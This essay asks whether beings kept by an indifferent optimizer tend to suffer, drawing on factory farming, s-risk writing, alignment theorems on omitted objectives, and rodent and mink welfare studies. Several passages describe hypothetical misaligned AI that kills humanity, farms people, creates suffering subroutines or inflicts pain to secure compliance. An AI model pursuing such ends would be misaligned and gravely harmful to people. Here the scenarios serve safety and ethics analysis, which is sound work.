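# Do sentient beings kept for use by an indifferent optimizer tend to suffer?

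## The argument that useful beings kept without concern will suffer

A sentient being is one whose experiences can feel good or bad to it. People keep such beings for use, including hens for eggs, mice for experiments, horses for hauling and, for much of history, other people for labour. Several writers on farm animals and on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if a keeper, which could be a company or a future AI, wants only the product and gives no weight to how the beings it keeps feel, their lives will tend to hold more suffering than happiness. Egg farms are the usual example.

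*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), briefly gives the example of farmed chickens. Humans have no more efficient way to get eggs than to have hens lay them. The executives of factory farms cared mainly about the number of eggs, and they put hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Neither these conditions nor the way farmers bred the birds required anyone to wish chickens harm. The chickens of a thousand years ago laid slowly and carried little meat, so farmers bred faster layers, and they bred meat birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

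Yudkowsky and Soares use the egg farm to answer the hope that an AI will keep humans around because they serve something it cares about. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the field, believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would end up loving humans because they are good at simplifying things. The AI company xAI similarly plans to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and trusts that it will want humans around. To test this reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares about symmetry. It could value humans for their left-right symmetry and for the many wheels they make, but the atoms of a human body could form more symmetrical objects, and purpose-built factories would make wheels faster than a civilization does. Even if the AI's notion of symmetry were so odd that only humans satisfied it, the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person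 alive, or engineer a more symmetrical one, than to keep the present population. It would also store these people using as few resources as possible rather than let them run around, so they would probably end up in farms.

The symmetry example makes a good case that such an AI would not choose free, healthy and happy people, but this is weaker than the claim that the people it kept would suffer. A life can fall far short of the best one available and still be good or neutral. Concluding that these people would suffer requires further premises, some of which concern the beings more than the keeper.

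### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Use: the agent keeps sentient beings for what they produce or do.
2. Indifference: it gives their welfare no weight, for or against.
3. Competition: the things that would make their lives go well cost yield, money or space.
4. Distress: their nervous systems evolved to answer unmet needs with bad feelings.
5. Persistence: the agent cannot remove those feelings, or gains too little by removing them to justify the cost.

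Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one living it, mainly how good or bad its experiences feel. An indifferent optimizer is an agent that meets the indifference premise and pursues its goal effectively.

The use premise describes instrumental use, which means keeping a being for its product or work and not for its own sake. It excludes an owner who keeps an old dog because she is fond of it. It also excludes an agent that has no use for the beings and so kills them or leaves them alone. If the agent kills them all, none are left to suffer. If it leaves them alone, they may suffer from hunger or disease, but not from being used.

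An indifferent keeper is neither kind nor cruel. A keeper with some concern for its animals has a reason to spend money on them, and how bad their lives become depends on how much concern it has. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement gives the example of campaigns against factory farms, in which people who dislike how the industry treats chickens pressure it to change. It argues that this pressure exists only because somebody with some power cares about chickens directly, since wanting eggs would not lead anyone to apply it.

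The competition premise is easier to doubt. A hen needs water to lay eggs, so even a manager who doesn't care about her will supply it, which also keeps her from being thirsty. If all her needs were like this, she would have a good life under an indifferent manager. The premise is that some needs are different. Room to walk about, for example, may cost more than it returns in eggs. Whether meeting a need costs more than it returns is an empirical question, and the answer can vary with the need and the kind of work.

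A being that lacks something it needs suffers only if the lack feels bad, and the distress premise says that it does. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that something like it occurs across a wide variety of animals. The premise excludes creatures that feel nothing when deprived. A keeper could deprive such creatures of everything except what they need to survive, and their lives would be neutral.

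The argument also depends on suffering persisting. A keeper might prevent it by giving painkillers, breeding animals that mind their conditions less, or building workers that cannot suffer. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* treats this as an open question for digital minds. If it is very easy to design them to suffer little, the guide argues, mass suffering among them is unlikely by default, and if it is hard, some agents will lack a strong enough reason to make the effort. But even if it is easy, an agent that gives suffering no weight has no reason to use any resources to prevent it. The beings it keeps will be spared distress only if distress interferes with their work or the design that suits the agent best happens to lack it.

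If any of the five fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect suffering. The beings might still suffer, for instance from malice, but that would need a separate argument.

### Indifference, malice and weak concern

A line of algebra helps to keep these attitudes apart. Let a keeper score each way of running its operation by

V = Y − C + wW

where Y is the value of what the beings yield, C is the cost of keeping them, W is their welfare, and w is the weight the keeper gives to that welfare. The keeper picks the option with the highest V. It is indifferent if w is zero, concerned if w is positive, and malicious if w is negative.

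Suppose a perch costs 1 unit over a hen's life, raises her welfare by 10 and doesn't affect her eggs. An indifferent keeper counts only the loss of 1 and does not install it. A keeper that gives the hen's welfare a weight of 0.05 counts her gain as 0.5, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't install the perch either, though it would install a free one. A keeper with a weight of 0.2 counts the gain as 2 and installs the perch. A malicious keeper with a weight of −0.2 would pay up to 2 units to remove an existing perch.

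A keeper with weak concern therefore houses beings the same way an indifferent one does whenever decent housing would take more resources than the keeper is willing to give up. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) groups the two together for this reason. It calls a risk "incidental" when an efficient way to reach some goal creates a lot of suffering that nobody is trying to cause. The agents may be indifferent, or they may prefer an alternative without suffering but be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. It calls a risk "agential" when somebody wants the harm, out of sadism, hatred or vengeance.

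The grouping affects how strongly factory farming supports the argument. Baumann (2017) points out that most people do not approve of animal suffering as such, so factory farming mostly reflects weak concern. If keepers and customers with a little concern have produced these conditions, keepers with none would have even less reason to improve them. This inference is not certain, since human keepers are also careless and bound by habit, and a more competent agent might avoid some suffering that serves no purpose.

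Whatever the agent's attitude, the suffering it causes can be either a by-product or coercive. By-product suffering results from how the agent gets something else, but doesn't help it get that thing. Coercive suffering is inflicted or threatened because it changes what someone does. If the pain disappeared and everything else stayed the same, the egg farmer would lose nothing, while an overseer who relies on the whip would lose his hold over the workers. DiGiovanni applies this distinction to slavery, arguing that the suffering slaveholders caused was in general not intentional, with corporal punishment as an exception. An agent can coerce without malice, since it may stop using the whip as soon as a method that takes fewer resources works as well. But the five premises explain only suffering that the agent tolerates, so coercion, in which pain raises yield, needs a separate explanation.

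Some uses fall between the two. Baumann counts experiments on sentient creatures among the incidental risks, because the experimenter wants knowledge. But an experimenter testing a painkiller needs the animal to be in pain. Baumann also suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals, citing evolution's use of pain. In a sufficiently complex artificial learner, such suffering would be part of how the system works.

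### Why "not valued" does not mean "bad"

Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately simple scale on which a mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A neutral life, in which good and bad experiences balance or are both absent, belongs at 0.

When the weight w is zero, the welfare term drops out of the keeper's score, and the welfare W takes whatever value the most profitable arrangement produces. Indifference alone gives no reason to expect that value to be below 0 rather than above it. (The next section discusses a theorem that gives conditions under which attributes left out of a goal fall.) The five premises do not fully establish that W is negative either. They imply some lasting distress, but a life is bad on balance only if the distress outweighs whatever pleasures remain.

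Sotala and Gloor offer two considerations that would make suffering more likely to predominate. The first is the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's novel, which holds that many undertakings need several separate things to go right and that a single failure can spoil the result. A life with ample food but no company would be an example. The second is negativity bias, the tendency of evolved minds to react more strongly to bad events than to equally large good ones. They cite a 2001 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which found this pattern across several areas of psychology, and work by Sonja Lyubomirsky on how people adapt to change. On average, people never fully recover their well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, while the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

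These findings come from people living ordinary lives. Sotala and Gloor use them to argue about how whole civilizations drift, and say the evidence suggests a bad outcome but does not guarantee one. It seems fair to apply the findings to captivity with the same caution. If bad events weigh more than good ones, a keeper that ignores both will leave most of its animals with lives that are bad overall, unless good events are much more common.

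There is some reason to think positive emotions will be less common than negative ones. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight from danger, whereas positive ones such as joy lead to play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. They reason that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might give its worker agents the negative emotions and leave out most of the positive ones, because it would have little use for workers who accumulate resources of their own. Their argument is about minds designed for their work. Hens and humans already have both kinds of emotion, but their keeper has just as little interest in providing for play.

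### How the argument developed

Most of this reasoning comes from a small literature on s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. Factory farming serves as the precedent, though Baumann notes that it is several orders of magnitude too small to be an s-risk itself.

Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) argued that space colonization would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor were somewhat more hopeful in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. They expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, but warned that good values don't ensure good outcomes and that technology has so far made things worse for farmed animals. Baumann's 2017 introduction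 described the mechanism as "technological capacity plus indifference". It argued that if large numbers of artificial minds were economically useful and people lacked moral concern for them, the conditions would closely resemble those of factory farming.

Sotala and Gloor's paper of the same year applied the idea to an AI whose makers had failed to give it human values. Such a system might put no intrinsic value on avoiding suffering. It could then create huge numbers of "suffering subroutines", component programs that feel something like pain as they work, or run detailed simulations of sentient beings to study them and then destroy them. Baumann's 2018 typology named the mechanism, and DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk added the historical case of slavery, an inexpensive way to get something that people permitted because they gave the victims no moral consideration. *The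 Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warned that if optimizing the performance of sentient AIs happened to cause suffering, people who took them for unfeeling machines might leave them in monotonous or painful work without rest. This warning is conditional on a link between performance and suffering, which is what the argument has to establish.

Nearly all of these arguments are about artificial minds, and the versions with human victims are newer. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book puts people in the farm, though only for the sake of argument. A forum post of March 2026, *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), tries to "rotate" the old analogy so that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, uses humans as humans use animals. The post adds dogs to the list of precedents, because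 people castrate them, confine them and breed them into shapes that cause chronic pain, all to satisfy desires that involve dogs but have little to do with their welfare. In July 2026 Leighton and Veldran, in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, listed what an uncontrolled misaligned AI might do, with separate entries for exploiting humans as resources, for causing suffering as a side effect of optimizing for other goals, and for inflicting suffering to secure compliance or deter resistance. The last two entries correspond to by-product and coercive suffering.

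For artificial minds, the weak points of the argument are the distress and persistence premises, because whoever builds a digital mind from scratch may be able to leave out the capacity for distress. Humans already have that capacity. For them the doubtful premise is the use premise, since it is not obvious what a superintelligence would want them for.

### Three rival expectations

Plenty of people would expect something other than suffering, and their reasons attack different premises.

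Neglect might leave lives near neutral, since a keeper that does not care has no motive to hurt anyone and must supply food and shelter to get its product, and living things adapt. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study that favours this view, in which Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) found that people in the slums of Calcutta were less satisfied with life than people in more affluent conditions, but more satisfied than one might guess. A mother who had lost two daughters spoke of her joy in her surviving son, her marriage and her daily prayer. Sotala and Gloor answer that the study mostly measured how people judge their lives, which is different from how often they feel bad, and that feelings depend more on autonomy, respect and having others to count on. The mother's comments also suggest another reply, which is that a keeper that wanted only her labour would have no reason to leave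 her a son, a husband or a faith. The study shows that people can bear poverty better than outsiders suppose, but it is much weaker evidence about captivity.

The second expectation is that competition will not lead to suffering, because sick and miserable beings produce less and so productive ones have to be kept well. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this case in *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts a world of emulated human brains that spend most of their time working and are generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his optimism depends on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide, and that he gives no reason to expect a happy future if they do not. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out in 2014 that nobody can be sure happy minds are the most productive under all conditions, and that anxious ones might do more work. These objections are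 fair, but they do not settle whether productivity and welfare usually go together. The meat chicken that cannot walk shows that high yield can coexist with very poor welfare, but not that it usually does, and the two may remain closely linked in work that calls for initiative or trust.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hold the third view, that a capable agent would keep no such beings at all. They compare the human farm to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, and observe that there are better ways to generate both. Cattle are a similar case. Raising cows for beef takes a great deal of land, and companies are trying to make beef more directly. If humans were better at rearranging atoms, there would be far fewer cows. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same supplement, they write that an AI is overwhelmingly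 more likely to kill everyone. Ben West made a gentler version of the argument in a 2017 essay, which Sotala and Gloor discuss. West argued that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that efficiency could end animal suffering once growing meat from cells is cheaper than raising animals, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. West conceded that the same laziness might one day lead people to fill simulated game worlds with characters who can suffer.

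This third objection challenges only the premise that sentient beings would be kept for use. It gives no reason to think that any who were kept would suffer less. Its strength depends on how capable the agent is. The March 2026 post argues that the danger arises when an agent wants things it can't make for itself, and infers that weaker misaligned AIs would cause more suffering than stronger ones. Humans, for example, still keep hens in cages because they want eggs and can't yet make them without hens.

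## What optimization models say about welfare that nobody values

When a keeper gives no weight to the welfare of the beings it keeps, their welfare is a side effect of whatever arrangement is most profitable. Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, in which a powerful AI pursues a goal that leaves out some things people care about. They have used models to derive conditions under which the omitted things get worse, and conditions under which they get very bad.

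### Why attributes left out of a goal fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The paper's model describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. A robot receives a goal that mentions only J of these attributes (J < L), and it changes the world step by step to score as highly on that goal as it can.

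The robot cannot reach every combination of attributes, because they draw on a shared resource. The possible states s of the world satisfy R(s) ≤ 0, where R rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute k also has a lower bound, b_k. In one of the paper's examples, a website recommends content to users whose attention is limited. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the goal because well-being and diversity are hard to measure.

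Theorem 1 concerns the case where the process converges, which means that the world settles into some final state s*. Every attribute that the goal doesn't mention then ends at its lower bound:

s*_k = b_k for every unmentioned attribute k.

While any unmentioned attribute k is above its bound b_k, the robot can improve its score. It can lower k by a small amount ε, which frees some of the resource because R rises with every attribute, and use that resource to raise a mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is possible, and it scores higher because the goal includes j but not k. The world therefore cannot settle until every unmentioned attribute has reached its bound.

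This proof applies to anything that takes up the resource and that the goal ignores, whether or not people value it, so k could be the welfare of a hen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a robot that raises an attribute the goal mentions at the rate ε while an unmentioned one falls at the rate 1/ε. The robot's score goes up however small ε is. An indifferent keeper would therefore always accept the trade, while a keeper with even slight concern for the hen would refuse it once ε was small enough.

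Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that Theorem 1 is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". An attribute can sit at its lower bound without much harm if the bound is not very low, or if gains elsewhere make up for it. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for serious harm. For any level u, however low, optimizing any goal that omits an attribute will bring the state's total value to people down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states with a value of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, the condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

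The proof uses the same swap. Compactness ensures that, among the possible states worth at least u, one scores highest on the robot's goal. If k can fall further from there, the robot can lower k, raise j, and beat the score of every state worth at least u. It will therefore end up in a state worth less than u. With some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if each attribute adds less and less value per unit of resource as it grows, which is a common assumption in economics.

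### Welfare that competes with output and welfare that raises it

The theorems assume that raising an attribute always uses up some of the shared resource. This is often false for the welfare of kept beings. A hen deprived of water, for example, stops laying, which leaves the farmer with less to spend on anything else. The swap in the proof, which lowers one attribute to free up resources for another, then fails.

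Improving an animal's welfare can leave its keeper with more or less of what the keeper wants. Gentle handling can raise output, whereas pain relief during castration mostly leaves the keeper with less because it costs money. Spending on the same need can have either effect, depending on how well the need is already met. An indifferent keeper spends on a need only as long as each extra dollar brings in more than a dollar's worth of product. By the time it stops, a hen is probably no longer thirsty, but she may still be very short of room.

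The agricultural economist John McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare: ethics, economics and productivity*, draws the relation between an animal's welfare and its output as a curve. It starts at A, with an animal that nobody is trying to make productive, such as one in the wild. Feeding it, sheltering it, treating its diseases and keeping predators away increase both its output and its welfare, up to B. Beyond B, farmers can raise output only by methods that make the animal's life worse. The curve ends at C, where the animal can't survive the strain. McInerney concludes that if nobody values welfare, it is rational to operate as close to C as is prudent.

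Farms in modern societies do not go that far because laws against cruelty set a minimum, and because many farmers and customers want better than the minimum. Such a law raises b_k in Theorem 1 and protects the animals to that extent. But where more welfare means less output, an indifferent farmer will provide exactly the legal minimum.

McInerney calls the curve a conceptual framework and does not derive it from data. Part of it is plausible even without data, because the best treatment for an animal and the most profitable one would coincide only by luck. If some change beyond B raises output, an indifferent keeper will make it, so we should expect such keepers to go past the point that suits the animal best. This doesn't tell us how far they go, and a keeper might stop just beyond B, where the animal still lives well.

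McInerney argues from diminishing returns that on intensive farms each further gain in productivity has reduced the animals' welfare more than the last, so farmers could improve welfare appreciably for a fairly small loss of output. By his figures, the average cow gave twice as much milk as in his grandfather's generation, and a typical meat chicken reached 2 kg in 40 days rather than 70. They measure how much farmers gained from breeding, feeding and housing, but not how much the animals' welfare fell.

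### A crowded shed

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. Suppose n animals share a shed. Each yields 10 − n units of product, because crowding makes them all less productive. Each has a welfare of 3 − n, where 0 is a neutral life.

| Animals in the shed | Yield of each | Total yield | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
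| 4 | 6 | 24 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −3 |

With n animals in the shed, total yield is n(10 − n), which is highest at n = 5. An indifferent keeper therefore puts in five, and each has a life well below neutral.

Happier animals do produce more in this shed. An animal on its own yields 9 units and lives well, and each extra animal lowers the yield and welfare of all the others. This doesn't protect them, because the keeper is trying to get the most from the whole shed, not from each animal. Hanson's forecast of happy working minds relies on the hope that productive beings have to be kept well, and that hope therefore needs more than a link between an individual's welfare and its output. The outcome also depends on what is scarce. Suppose each animal costs 6 units to obtain. The keeper's net return is then n(10 − n) − 6n, which is highest at n = 2, where each animal has a welfare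 of 1. An indifferent keeper has more reason to give its animals room when they are expensive to replace.

*Animal welfare and efficient farming* cites studies of meat chickens in which financial returns rose as farmers kept more birds in a given space, but so did lameness, bruising and scratching. These findings support the direction of the trade-off in the example, but they don't establish that the birds' lives fall below neutral, since that depends on everything else in those lives.

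In the shed, a little concern for the animals would make some difference, but it would take much more to make their lives neutral. Suppose the keeper gives a weight w to the animals' combined welfare, which is n(3 − n) for n animals. Going from five animals to four reduces yield by 1 unit and raises combined welfare from −10 to −4, so the keeper will do it only if w is more than 1/6. Going from four to three, where life is neutral, reduces yield by another 3 units and raises combined welfare by 4, so w must be more than 3/4.

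Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover weak concern, because an attribute is either in the goal or missing from it. The philosopher Sven Neth criticized the model for this in 2026, pointing out that a goal might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up his point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), where they studied goals that include all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They found that when the possible states are bounded, some goal of this kind drives human value down to a given level if and only if a state on the frontier has human value that low.

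Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and has learned to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it has learned the wrong trade-off between them, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely. They stress that they prove only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Any goal that gives some weight to every attribute still leads to the frontier, so an AI with such a goal would not pass up a chance to improve one attribute without worsening another, whereas an indifferent keeper, which gives welfare no weight, might.

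### Where the neutral point lies

If each animal's welfare is 8 − n instead of 3 − n and the yields stay the same, the keeper still chooses five animals, because it ignores their welfare. Each animal now has a welfare of 3. They would be happier with fewer companions, up to a welfare of 7 for an animal on its own. Crowding harms them as much as before, but their lives are now good.

Theorem 1 also holds if we add 5 to every possible value of an unmentioned attribute, including its lower bound. So the theorem implies that welfare which competes with output will fall as low as it can, but it doesn't establish whether a life at that level is good, neutral or bad. Theorem 2 doesn't establish this either, because it guarantees a very bad outcome only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

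In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, the omitted attributes would stop at zero. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with every attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of about 14. Pushing those two below zero wouldn't help, because the square of a negative number is positive and also counts toward the limit. In the general model, by contrast, lowering an attribute always frees up resources. The stop at zero comes from the formula chosen for the example, so it isn't evidence that neglected well-being stops at neutral in real communities.

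For kept beings, the lower bound on welfare is the worst condition in which they still produce what the keeper wants. If the distress premise holds, that bound could be far below neutral, because they can keep producing while in a very unpleasant state. Only evidence about the beings themselves can show how low it is.

Researchers make a related distinction about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, or roughly on how often the gap is extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same shift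 from weak to strong in AI training, where the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero and then turns negative as extreme gaps become more common.

The strong version does not imply suffering. "Harmful" here means that more optimization makes things worse than they were, but they can still be good. In the second shed, each animal the keeper adds makes life worse for the others, yet all five still live well above neutral.

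### Arbitrary goals, opposite goals and beings kept alive

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) appears to count against the expectation of suffering. The paper gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the true preferences of an AI's designer, then considers what happens when the AI pursues something else. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as it was. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective that carries no information about what the designer wants would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest on that objective. Marklund and colleagues expect the result to have a value close to zero, because the vast majority of outcomes do.

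They call this a catastrophe because it is so much worse than the present, but they add that an AI could do much worse still. If it maximized the exact opposite of the designer's preferences, the result would typically be far below zero. Such an AI would need to know what people value in order to bring about the reverse. An indifferent AI has no such aim, which might suggest that it would produce a worthless world rather than a terrible one.

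Marklund and colleagues assume, but do not prove, the near-zero value in the scenarios they have in mind. Their main theorem is about how much information a designer must supply to get a safe result, and it treats the values of different outcomes as statistically independent. The assumption is still reasonable for its purpose. If a machine rearranges matter for reasons unrelated to people, the most likely result is a world without people, where nobody suffers.

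If we assume that the agent keeps people or animals alive, we exclude most outcomes. Say there are a million possible outcomes, and a thousand contain living people while the rest contain no one and are worth 0. If those thousand are worth −0.8 on average, the average over the whole million is −0.0008, and if they are worth +0.8, it is +0.0008. Both averages are close to zero, so a near-zero average is almost no evidence about the lives of people who are kept.

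The goal of someone who uses living beings, such as "more eggs" or "more labour", is connected to their welfare, because the same body produces the eggs and feels the crowding. The goal is therefore not arbitrary in Marklund and colleagues' sense, which requires that an objective have no connection to what is good or bad for anyone. Pursuing it could lower welfare or raise it. In the first shed, total yield rises and welfare falls with each animal added, up to the fifth, so over that range an indifferent keeper does exactly what a malicious one would do. A sixth animal would lower both yield and welfare, so the indifferent keeper leaves it out, while a keeper that wanted only misery would go on adding animals. Where good treatment raises output, an indifferent keeper does what a kind one would do, until the extra returns no longer cover the cost.

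Keeping beings alive can also prolong their suffering. The keeper has to prevent conditions that would kill them quickly, but not painful ones that they survive and that don't reduce the yield. In the wild, a badly injured animal often dies soon, but a keeper may keep one alive for years with a painful injury that doesn't stop it from producing.

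## Distress in laboratory rodents kept in bare cages

Scientists use at least 120 million mice and rats a year. Most live in bare housing, which supplies food and water but little chance to explore, hide or nest. Many have cage mates, but some live alone. A typical cage is the size of a shoebox, with a layer of bedding on the floor, whereas wild rodents dig burrows, build warm nests and may roam over hundreds of square metres. But caged mice don't have to search for food or avoid predators, and people mostly leave them alone between procedures. If neglect tends to produce neutral lives, we should expect these animals' lives to be neutral.

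The keepers of laboratory rodents are not strictly indifferent, since ethics committees review experiments and many countries set minimum standards for cages. *Bored at home?*, a systematic review of research on better cages, notes that housing recommendations developed mainly to standardize experiments and meet basic needs such as water and food, and that saving resources and staff costs also matters. Most experiments don't require the animals to be bored or cold, so any distress the cage causes is by-product suffering, as it is for caged hens and sows in stalls.

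### Illness and death in standard cages

In people, chronic stress worsens several diseases and shortens life. In *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (2022), Cait, Cait and colleagues reasoned that if standard cages distress rodents, the cages should also harm the animals' health. They pooled experiments that compared standard cages with "enriched" ones, which added things like running wheels, nesting material or objects to gnaw and climb. They published their plan in advance, screened 10,094 publications and analysed 214 studies of 6,495 animals. They excluded studies in which only one group was housed with other animals, so loneliness can't explain any difference in health.

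The animals in standard cages did worse on all five diseases that had enough studies. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual animals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Disease | Studies | How much worse in standard cages |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 |
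| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 |

Experimenters induce these diseases in rodents, so the figures describe how ill the animals became, not how often they fell ill. The data on deaths don't have this limitation. Across 38 studies, animals in standard cages were 48% more likely to die at any given time than animals in enriched housing, and 55% more likely among those without an induced disease. Enriched housing lengthened median survival by 9.3%, while resveratrol, a leading life-extending compound, lengthens it by 4.1%.

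Only 35% of the original experiments reported that the people measuring the outcomes did not know how each animal was housed. By the highest estimate Cait and colleagues found, this lack of blinding inflates effects by 0.19, far less than the differences in the table. Many experiments also treated cage mates as independent cases, although the experimenters had varied the housing by cage. Nine small studies reported enormous effects, which suggests that other small studies found nothing and went unpublished. Cait and colleagues still found a substantial effect after removing those nine, and they saw no sign of missing studies in the data on deaths.

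It is less certain that distress caused the illness. In about half of the disease studies, the better cages added only a running wheel. Exercise or the warmth of a nest could slow a disease even in an animal that was never distressed. The benefit was about as large in studies that added other things but no wheel, which suggests that exercise is not the whole explanation, but there were only 18 of these studies. Two-thirds of all the studies also failed to describe their standard cages properly, and Cait and colleagues suspect that this hid real differences between types of improvement.

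Keepers can easily overlook a mouse's need for warmth, because cold mice go on living and supplying data. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, a review of earlier reviews, describes an experiment in which mice in ventilated cages without shelters developed tissue changes typical of chronic cold stress. According to *Using Mice to Model Human Disease*, researchers who think about housing at all mostly assume that the official guidelines are already optimal for the animals.

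### Pessimism, boredom and repetitive behaviour

People in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous signs as bad news. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes a test of mood in rats that Harding, Paul and Mendl based on this tendency in 2004. The rats learned to press a lever after one tone to get a reward, and not to press it after another tone to avoid a burst of white noise. The experimenters then played a tone of intermediate pitch to see whether the rats would press the lever, as if expecting the reward, or hold back, as if expecting the noise. Rats living in unpredictable cage conditions behaved more pessimistically than the control rats.

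This experiment showed that housing can affect how a rat interprets an ambiguous tone, but it compared unpredictable housing with stable housing, not bare cages with better ones. Cait and colleagues cite several later studies in which standard cages made rodents more pessimistic. In *Happy hamsters?*, extra enrichment made hamsters more optimistic about mildly ambiguous cues, and removing it made them less optimistic. However, Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014) found the reverse of the 2004 result in *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*, with control rats more pessimistic and more anxious than rats in unpredictable housing. Perhaps unpredictable housing can relieve monotony as well as cause fear, or perhaps the test is less reliable than it first appeared.

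The best evidence on boredom comes from mink, which are carnivores, not rodents, but fur farms keep them in similarly bare cages. Observers had often called caged animals bored, apathetic or depressed without defining the words, and one research group had described the same piglets as bored in one paper and apathetic in another. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, distinguished these states by how an animal in each should respond to stimulation. A bored animal should want stimulation of any kind, an apathetic one should lack interest in everything, and one with anhedonia, a loss of the capacity for pleasure, should lose interest in rewards.

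| State | Interest in unpleasant things | Interest in neutral things | Interest in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | High | High | High |
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Anhedonia | Normal | Low | Low |

Sixteen mink had lived for about seven months in plain wire cages with a nest box. Thirteen others had the same cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. Meagher and Mason presented all 29 with ten stimuli, including puffs of air, a handling glove, a scented candle and a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase. The mink in plain cages made contact with the stimuli sooner and investigated them for longer, even the unpleasant ones. They showed no more fear than the others and ate more treats, though the difference in treats eaten was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

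This is the pattern we would expect if the mink were bored. Meagher and Mason can't be certain that boredom feels the same to a mink as it does to a person, but they compare caged animals to prisoners serving life sentences, who are bored by their unchanging surroundings. People consistently report that such monotony is unpleasant. The mink in plain cages also spent more time lying still with their eyes open, and this was weakly linked to greater interest in the stimuli. If the link holds up in further studies, a mink that appears to be resting peacefully may be bored.

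Repetitive behaviour is a more familiar sign of poor housing. Caged mink pace and caged mice gnaw the bars, and both do it more in bare cages, so a high rate of pacing on a farm is a reason to suspect the cages. But repetitive behaviour is a poor guide to which individuals are worst off, and a mink that lies still may be no better off than one that paces. The mink that paced most showed the least interest in the stimuli, and Meagher and Mason mention a suggestion that some repetitive behaviour works as "do-it-yourself" enrichment, though their data can't establish that pacing helps.

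Most later research also suggests that better cages help. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a review of animals farmed for fur, reports that more complex enrichment reduces pacing, stress hormones and signs of boredom in mink, but that nobody yet knows whether all individuals benefit equally. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* (2025) notes that guidelines in Canada and the United States now call for each pen to contain at least one object that the mink can handle.

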